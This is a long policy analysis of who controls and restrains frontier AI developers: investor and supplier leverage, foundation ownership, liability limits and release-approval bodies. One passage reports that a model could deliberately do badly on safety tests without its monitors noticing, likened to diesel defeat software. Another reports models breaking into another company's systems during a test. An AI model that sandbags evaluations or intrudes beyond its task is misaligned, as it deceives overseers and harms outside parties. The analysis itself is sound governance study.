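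In its accounts, Microsoft treats OpenAI as an equity-method investment, the usual category under American accounting rules for an investor with significant influence but not control. Investors with more than 20% of the votes normally use this method, so the classification is weak evidence about what happened in any particular dispute.

### Anthropic's suppliers and their non-voting stock

The Class N stock that Anthropic has issued to its partners carries no vote, but it generally converts into ordinary Class A voting stock if the holder sells it to an outsider. Partners can therefore sell it for close to the normal price.

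Seven suppliers and chip companies bought $26 billion of Class N in a private sale alongside the November 2026 listing. According to Zinner, Google paid about $10 billion, AMD $2.5 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion. NVIDIA, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC bought the rest, about $12.5 billion. Amazon did not take part but remains one of the largest shareholders because of its earlier investments.

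| Partner | Shareholding | What it supplies | Financing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | Anthropic's main cloud, and up to five gigawatts of new capacity | Earlier notes that converted into shares |
| Google | 13.4% | Cloud computing, and its own AI chips | Up to $10 billion more, on conditions |
| Broadcom | About $1 billion of stock | Chips and computing equipment | $42 billion of notes to cover chip rent |
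| AMD | $2.5 billion of stock | Chips | Up to $2.5 billion more as its chips reach delivery and deployment milestones |

The percentages come from Anthropic's final prospectus and count only shares already issued. Rijo reports that Amazon's agreement caps its stake at 12%, which seems to conflict with the 14.6% figure. The cap may be based on a total that includes shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as those for employees. Amazon's notes alone convert into 1.84 billion shares, which Cape Fear Advisors values at $152.8 billion at the offer price. That is about a tenth of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation and would be below the cap.

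Votes would have given Amazon and Google little power. If Class N shared the 49.9% of general votes that Class A now has, Amazon would have about 7.3% and Google about 6.7%, and the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) would still choose the whole board. The partners' lack of votes will matter more once the founders' share of the votes lapses.

Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, argues that large technology companies avoid controlling stakes in AI developers only because control would raise "red flags". That would explain why these companies accept non-voting stock. Anthropic also has reason to prefer non-voting stock, since a board that Amazon or Google could influence would be less able to protect the company's mission. Both explanations can be true, and the terms of the stock would be the same under either.

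The financing contracts are a more likely source of influence. Rijo reports that Broadcom's notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion at once and paid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. This saves Anthropic cash early on but makes Broadcom a major creditor, with a claim many times larger than its shareholding. Zinner adds that suppliers' contracts cover what happens if rent goes unpaid.

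Google can make some of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. In October, Rijo put the amount at $30 billion. Zinner reports that $20 billion was still available just before the listing and that Google's share purchase reduced this to $10 billion. Such a condition could penalise caution even if Google didn't intend it to. If the LTBT's directors delayed a model for safety reasons, Anthropic might miss its revenue target and lose access to the money.

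For now that penalty would be small, because $10 billion is about 4% of Anthropic's cash reserves. Zinner also cautions that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The rights would matter more if Anthropic had spent most of its reserves and was waiting for new chips.

An investor that also supplies chips therefore still has influence without votes, but that influence is narrower. Amazon cannot use Class N shares to elect a friendly director or vote for a takeover, and would have to rely on a contract that Anthropic's directors agreed to. The directors can best limit Amazon's influence before they sign. They could insist that a delay for safety testing never counts as a missed target or a default, and ask the LTBT's trustees to review any contract that says otherwise.

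Anthropic's partners sell its Claude models through their clouds, but Anthropic has not announced a licence as broad as the one OpenAI gave Microsoft, which includes rights to model weights and research methods. Without such a licence, a partner would find it much harder to keep offering a model after Anthropic withdrew it, which gives Anthropic a clear advantage over OpenAI.

### Competition between suppliers

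Defenders of these partnerships reply that no single supplier threatens a developer that has several competing ones. In its Series H funding announcement, Anthropic listed new computing agreements with Amazon, with Google and Broadcom, and with SpaceX. It also noted that Claude was available on the three largest clouds, which means no single distributor could cut Anthropic off from most business customers.

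OpenAI has also raised money from companies other than Microsoft. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 2026) announced $110 billion of investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from NVIDIA and SoftBank. It also announced a commercial partnership with Amazon. Microsoft gave up its remaining exclusivity two months later. The timing suggests that having a rich alternative to Microsoft strengthened OpenAI's position, although in return Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue.

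Competition among suppliers works best when they have spare capacity. If a developer buys equal amounts of computing from five suppliers and one withdraws, it loses 20% of its capacity, and each of the other four has to supply 25% more to make up the difference. Replacing the lost capacity could take many months during a chip shortage. Programs written for Google's chips may also need substantial changes to run well on NVIDIA's or Amazon's.

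The suppliers are also less independent of one another than they appear. TSMC makes the most advanced chips for NVIDIA, AMD and Google, so trouble at TSMC would affect all three. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, roughly 5% of OpenAI. Microsoft and NVIDIA have also invested in both developers. A developer that left Amazon for Microsoft after a dispute would therefore still be relying on an investor in its main rival.

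Having more suppliers protects a board from one partner's demands, such as a worse price or an exclusive contract, but it offers less protection against demands that all the partners share. Every company that sells computing power earns more when developers train larger models and serve more customers, so no supplier would benefit if a board stopped training for six months.

### Licences and joint ventures at foundation-owned companies

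Foundation-owned companies have also depended on competitors. Hershey makes Kit Kat bars in the United States under a licence from Nestlé, which owns the brand in most other countries, and makes Cadbury chocolate there under another licence. The Kit Kat licence is long-term, but Nestlé could take the brand back if Hershey changed hands. This right made Hershey less valuable to any buyer except Nestlé when the Hershey trustees put the company up for sale in 2002. Nestlé and Cadbury, which were both Hershey's business partners and its competitors, made a joint bid for it.

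The licence gave Nestlé influence over a sale of Hershey but very little over the company's ordinary business, because it covered only a few brands and Hershey could have kept selling its own chocolate without them. Microsoft's licence covers all of OpenAI's models and products except its consumer hardware.

Bosch instead limited a partner's rights by confining the partnership to a separate company. In 1967 it combined its household appliance business with that of Siemens, a competitor in several other markets, in a company that each owned equally. A serious disagreement could have deadlocked the appliance company, but Siemens had no shares in Bosch and no claim on its car-parts technology. Bosch bought Siemens out for €3 billion in a deal that closed in January 2015, and the appliance company kept a licence to use the Siemens brand. An AI developer could likewise put a partnership for one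 product, such as a medical model, into a separate company. This would be much harder with general models, because all the developer's products rely on the same technology.

Novo Nordisk's supply problem was closer to that of an AI developer. Demand for Ozempic and Wegovy exceeded its capacity to fill injection pens, and it relied partly on Catalent, an American contractor. In December 2024 Novo Holdings, the Novo Nordisk Foundation's investment company, bought Catalent for $16.5 billion and sold three of its factories to Novo Nordisk for $11 billion. Eli Lilly, Novo Nordisk's main competitor in weight-loss drugs, was also a Catalent customer and objected to the purchase because its rival's controlling owner would own one of its suppliers.

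Buying Catalent solved Novo Nordisk's supply problem but left Lilly relying on a supplier tied to a competitor, much as OpenAI relies on Microsoft. Anthropic could easily afford a company of Catalent's size, but neither it nor OpenAI could realistically buy Amazon, Google or NVIDIA, which are among the most valuable companies in the world.

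## Harm to people outside the company and who can prevent it

Owners have a good reason to be careful because they lose money if their company fails. This incentive protects the public fairly well if the worst accident would cost no more than the company is worth. If a product could do much more damage than that, the owners can still lose only the company, and other people bear the rest of the loss.

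### What an owner can lose

Suppose a company worth 1,000 can release a new product. With 99% probability, the product adds 50 to the company's value. With 1% probability, it destroys the company and does 100,000 of harm to outsiders. The owner's expected gain is:

0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 39.5

The outsiders' expected loss is 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000, so the result for everyone together is:

39.5 − 1,000 = −960.5

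An owner who cared only about money would release the product. The threat of lawsuits would not change this, because the company could pay at most 1,000 of the 100,000, and the law normally protects shareholders from paying the rest. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem". People who could never pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it.

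The same figures show how much risk the owner would accept. Let *g* be the gain, *W* the company's value, *H* the harm to outsiders and *p* the probability of disaster. The owner gains on average if:

*p* < *g* / (*g* + *W*)

Everyone together gains only if:

*p* < *g* / (*g* + *W* + *H*)

The owner's limit is 4.8%, while the limit for everyone together is about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. The owner would therefore accept a risk nearly 100 times too high. The owner's limit would stay at 4.8% even if the possible harm were ten times greater, because *H* does not appear in the owner's formula.

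A foundation with 26% of the company, as the OpenAI Foundation had in October 2025, would expect to gain about 10.3, so its financial interest would also favour release. If nearly all its wealth were in the company, a disaster would end its grants, and it might fear that more than an ordinary investor would. But it would refuse to release only if it weighed the loss at about five times the sum involved, and it would have to weigh it at about 100 times that sum for its limit to match the one for everyone together. Spreading its wealth across many companies could make it more careful, because part of the 100,000 would then fall on its other investments.

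Trustees with no stake, like those of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), would expect no financial gain from the release and no financial loss from the disaster. Their decision would therefore depend on how much they cared about outsiders and what they knew. If the company's managers told them that the risk was 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, even trustees who counted every outsider's loss would approve the release.

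The example also leaves out any benefit to customers beyond what they pay. If that benefit were more than about 970 when things went well, society as a whole would gain from the release despite the risk. Such a benefit is quite possible, since William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations. Directors who cared about the public would therefore need good estimates of both the harm and the benefit, and could not just refuse every dangerous product.

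### Drugs, diesel software and AI models

Some foundation-owned companies also make products that can seriously harm people. In June 2025 the European Medicines Agency concluded that semaglutide, the active ingredient in Novo Nordisk's Ozempic and Wegovy, can damage the optic nerve and cause loss of sight in up to 1 in 10,000 users. These cases appear one patient at a time, so doctors can report them, regulators can add a warning, and other patients can decide whether to keep taking the drug.

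Bosch supplied engine-control devices to Volkswagen and other carmakers, some with software that let diesel cars emit more nitrogen oxides on the road than in official tests. Guillaume Chossière and colleagues estimated in 2017 that the excess emissions from Volkswagen's cars in Germany had caused about 1,200 early deaths across Europe. Volkswagen took most of the blame and paid more than €30 billion in fines, repairs and compensation. German prosecutors fined Bosch €90 million in 2019, about 0.1% of its yearly sales, for failing to supervise its staff properly. Foundation ownership did not stop Bosch from supplying the software, and a fine of that size would have given its owners little financial reason to look for it.

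OpenAI plans for much greater harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for deciding whether a model is safe to develop and release, defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic used almost the same definition of a catastrophe in its first safety policy, in 2023. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm:

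- helping people make biological or chemical weapons, which at the highest level could cause millions of deaths
- finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems, including military and industrial ones
- speeding up AI research so much that people can no longer identify new risks in time or keep control of the system

OpenAI tracks a model's ability only if the harm it could cause would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A drug's side effects differ mainly in that they usually leave time to warn other patients.

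American agencies value each prevented death at more than $10 million when they weigh new regulations. At that value, a million deaths would be a loss of more than $10 trillion, at least eight times OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, so the problem in the example would apply to OpenAI's owners. Damage of $300 billion, the lower end of the definition, would be about a quarter of the company's value, and owners who expected to pay for it would have a strong reason to prevent it. Limits on owners' losses therefore weaken their caution mainly in the worst cases.

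The diesel deaths have already happened, though their number is an estimate, while no AI model has yet caused harm on either scale. But in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, so the risk to outsiders is more than theoretical.

### Government checks before and after release

Novo Nordisk cannot market a new drug, or an existing drug for a new use, until a regulator approves it. The company tested semaglutide on more than 17,000 people for over three years before the US Food and Drug Administration let it market Wegovy for preventing heart attacks and strokes. If the managers, the board and the foundation all misjudged a drug, the regulator could still refuse it.

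Neither American nor European law makes AI developers obtain comparable approval. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount OpenAI took in as revenue about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The European Commission has more power. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of the most capable models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, which is about $1.2 billion for OpenAI at its current rate of revenue. It can also order a model off the market.

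In May 2026, OpenAI wrote a separate policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with both sets of rules. Under this policy, OpenAI documents its risk assessment for each covered model and reports serious incidents to the authorities. *Not For Private Gain* criticises it as weaker than the Preparedness Framework, because it lacks the commitment to stop developing a model at the highest risk level and makes outside testing optional. The criticism matters because California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the weaker policy.

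The US government can also block a model without a licensing law, as its export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 showed in June 2026. But it imposed the controls three days after the model's release, during a dispute about the seriousness of a flaw. A drug regulator settles such questions before patients take the drug, under rules the company knows in advance.

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety evidence before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's long-term goal is a "safety case", the kind of detailed safety argument that aviation and nuclear companies use, though it admits that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous for AI. They would protect the public much better if someone other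 than the developer judged them.

Approval also depends on the quality of the test. Diesel cars needed approval before sale, but their software detected the official test and reduced emissions while it lasted. AI models could create a similar problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could deliberately do badly in safety tests without its monitors detecting it. OpenAI had pushed the model to do this, and found no sign that it generally broke safety rules more often than its predecessor. A regulator would still need to design tests that account for this ability.

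### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

Before OpenAI releases a major new model, staff write one report on its abilities and, if it may be dangerous, another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI managers, reviews the reports and advises the chief executive, Sam Altman. He or his delegate makes the final decision and can accept any risk that remains.

The advisory group has little independence from him. He or his delegate appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without it. The Preparedness Framework states that the group cannot "filibuster", meaning it cannot block a decision by refusing to finish its review. The group could still make an unsafe release harder to defend, because OpenAI records its advice and employees can ask for a summary.

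The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee is the main check on the chief executive. The framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, and allows the committee to review his decisions and the board to reverse them. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General that October goes further. It lets the committee halt a model that meets OpenAI's own risk limits, and it allows only the mission to count in safety and security decisions. It also sets these conditions:

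- OpenAI Group and the Foundation must sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions.
- The committee's chair can attend all of OpenAI Group's board meetings and must receive any additional safety information that its directors receive.
- The Foundation must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.
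- OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

The rule that directors may consider only the mission directly addresses the problem in the example. They may not count the Foundation's expected gain of 10.3, so they weigh only the benefits and harms to humanity. Delaware obtained much the same terms, including advance notice of significant governance changes (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

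A commentator quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) expected the committee to have a "pretty active role" but wanted to know who would sit on it. OpenAI had earlier named four members. If those four were still members, all but the chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on OpenAI Group's board. The law requires these three to ignore the share price when they consider a safety issue, but they must take the price into account in much of their other work.

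The committee's exact scope is also unclear because OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security issue. A decision to release a dangerous model presumably qualifies, but managers might more easily classify a military contract or a plan to test a model inside the company as ordinary business.

The attorneys general can enforce the agreements but have no right to approve individual models. California's attorney general can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco and hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but the memorandum provides that money for reviewing major transactions, such as a change of control, and does not mention safety tests. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, Delaware's office rarely intervenes in company charters, and when it does, the case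 usually concerns nonprofit hospitals. Both offices would need technical help to challenge OpenAI's judgment about a model.

### How the committee has used its power

Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, finds this encouraging but notes that the public does not know when or why the committee stepped in.

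The testimony is good evidence that the committee has real power. But getting managers to agree to delay a model is an easier test of that power than ordering them to halt one they want to sell. The managers' lack of resistance could mean that they respect the committee, or that it has never asked them to give up much.

The release of Astra later that year was a harder case. On 7 August OpenAI decided that the model might have reached "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in its framework. At that level, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but it had not yet written that standard.

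OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and was still holding back its largest planned run. It expected its new monitoring to use about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The same day, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

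On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level, and the company judged the safeguards sufficient. Astra had refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in a test of attempts to get around its cybersecurity restrictions, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning.

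None of these three OpenAI announcements mentions the Safety and Security Committee. It may have approved the pause and the release, or asked for changes in private. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI improvised the safeguards when it needed them, although its framework was supposed to set the standard first. The criticism is fair, because managers who write the standard after seeing the model can fit it to what they have already built.

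The pause is also some evidence that OpenAI's managers care about more than money, since they accepted delays and high costs without any known order from the committee. But they also had a financial reason for caution, because a second break-in at another company could have brought lawsuits and new restrictions. A delay that protected the public without benefiting OpenAI would be better evidence.

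It is also unclear how quickly the committee hears about problems inside the company. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, but advised that it did not need to be stopped. The committee's part-time members could not have overruled that advice if nobody told them about it. OpenAI has since said the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident.

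At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and OpenAI Group as the part that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have lost sight of the Foundation's duty to supervise. The remark is weak evidence, because Taylor was answering a question about research staff. It would be more worrying if the committee's members saw their role the same way.

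### Release decisions at Anthropic

The prospectus gives the LTBT power over directors but no direct power over models. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade or replace the four directors they elect, who would then have to outvote the other three and instruct the managers. The seven directors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, who also chairs the board.

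Anthropic's board also has looser duties on safety than OpenAI's. Anthropic describes only the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation, with the responsible development of advanced AI as its public purpose. The prospectus summary contains no separate rule for safety decisions.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a release | The chief executive or his delegate | Unclear from the prospectus, according to Stokel-Walker |
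| How the mission-minded body can stop it | The Foundation's committee can halt the model | The LTBT can replace four of seven directors |
| What directors may consider on safety | Only the mission | Shareholders, people affected and the public purpose |
| Who can enforce the directors' duty | The Foundation and two attorneys general | Shareholders |

In the example, directors who balanced the interests honestly would still refuse to release the product, because an expected loss of 1,000 for outsiders far exceeds a gain of 39.5 for shareholders. The looser duty matters more when the risk is uncertain, because directors who wanted to release the product could choose the lowest credible estimate and say they had considered everyone's interests.

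The people at risk could do little to prevent the harm. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter about OpenAI's restructuring, warned that the public cannot enforce a public benefit corporation's duties. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests, and they usually want more weight on profits. OpenAI partly avoids this weakness because a charity supervised by the attorneys general controls it. Anthropic relies on its trustees, who have no shares to protect but would need accurate information from managers and enough time to act.

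### Mandatory safety committees

Under Fan and Nguyen's proposal, state law would require every AI start-up to have a safety committee based on the audit committee of a listed American company. An audit committee checks the accounts, must disclose any members who lack independence, and handles employees' complaints about accounting. The safety committee would have three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. It would recommend rules for the company, order regular safety audits and supervise how managers carried them out.

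The proposed legal requirement would survive a change of chief executive and would cover developers that have no foundation or trust. The cost would be small for companies that spend billions on computing, although Fan and Nguyen accept that it would burden young companies that need all their money to compete.

But the committee would have less power than the one OpenAI already has. Fan and Nguyen would have it review, recommend and audit, and they do not propose letting it halt a release. Managers could listen to its advice and release the model anyway. The committee would also have less to rely on than an audit committee does, because AI safety has no agreed standard like those in accounting and no equivalent of the outside auditor who may refuse to approve the accounts.

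The committee's purpose is a more basic problem. Fan and Nguyen want it to study AI's "potential risks and benefits to the corporation" and to make safety a priority "for the benefit of the shareholders". In the example, the expected loss is only 10 to the corporation but 1,000 to outsiders, so a committee that served shareholders faithfully would recommend the release. To deal with the most dangerous products, the proposal would need a duty to outsiders like the one in OpenAI's agreements.

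Choosing members would be difficult too. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the website of the National Venture Capital Association, a trade group for start-up investors, could list willing researchers. That would be convenient, but it would give the investors' association a part in choosing the people meant to restrain the companies they fund. A scientific academy or a government safety institute would be a better source of names.

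The law might also fail to cover the companies it is mainly meant for, because Google and Meta are not start-ups and Anthropic is now a listed company worth more than $1 trillion. Each state's corporate law applies mainly to companies incorporated there, so a developer could avoid the requirement by reincorporating in another state. A federal rule for every company that trains models above a certain level of capability would solve both problems.

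### If a rival does not hold back

If a committee halts a model, the only effect may be that a competitor releases something similar first. Suppose a less careful rival is preparing the same product as the company in the example, and its version has a 2% chance of causing the same disaster. The expected loss to everyone combined would be 1,971 from the rival's release, about twice the 960.5 from the careful company's.

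If releasing first would keep the rival out of the market, the careful company should do so whenever the chance that the rival would otherwise release its version exceeds about 49%. But if the rival would release its version anyway, a second dangerous product would only add to the risk. The argument for going first therefore depends on the release deterring the rival. OpenAI and Anthropic have released competing models for years without deterring each other, so it is hard to believe that any single release would do so.

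The argument against long delays is stronger. A developer that falls far behind will have less money for safety research, find it harder to recruit, and have less influence over the industry's rules. OpenAI used this reasoning in its charter, where it wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence AI's effect on society. The reasoning could justify accepting some risk to stay among the leaders, but it can also excuse almost any release, because a developer can always say that it needs to keep up.

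Short delays seem to hurt developers much less. The government kept Anthropic's two most powerful models off the market for 18 days in June 2026, and five months later investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion. OpenAI paused important training for two weeks that summer and still released Astra in September. Neither case shows what would happen if a committee held back a model for a year.

OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful, well-intentioned project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish the charter as the principles it will follow, but OpenAI has not explained how it would decide that a project qualified. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, it must conclude that the overall risk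 will not rise meaningfully, announce the change and stay safer than the rival.

These conditions should prevent the worst kind of race. However, OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them, while it was losing customers. The Safety and Security Committee could still halt a model that OpenAI's own rules would allow.

Shared rules would make refusal easier. According to an AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants developers to prove their safeguards work before building AI beyond agreed levels of capability, partly because a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. The proposal does not yet specify the first level or how a developer would pass the check. Drug makers already have shared rules. If Novo Nordisk delays a drug to finish a safety trial, Eli Lilly cannot take its customers by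 skipping its own trial, because the same regulator has to approve both drugs.
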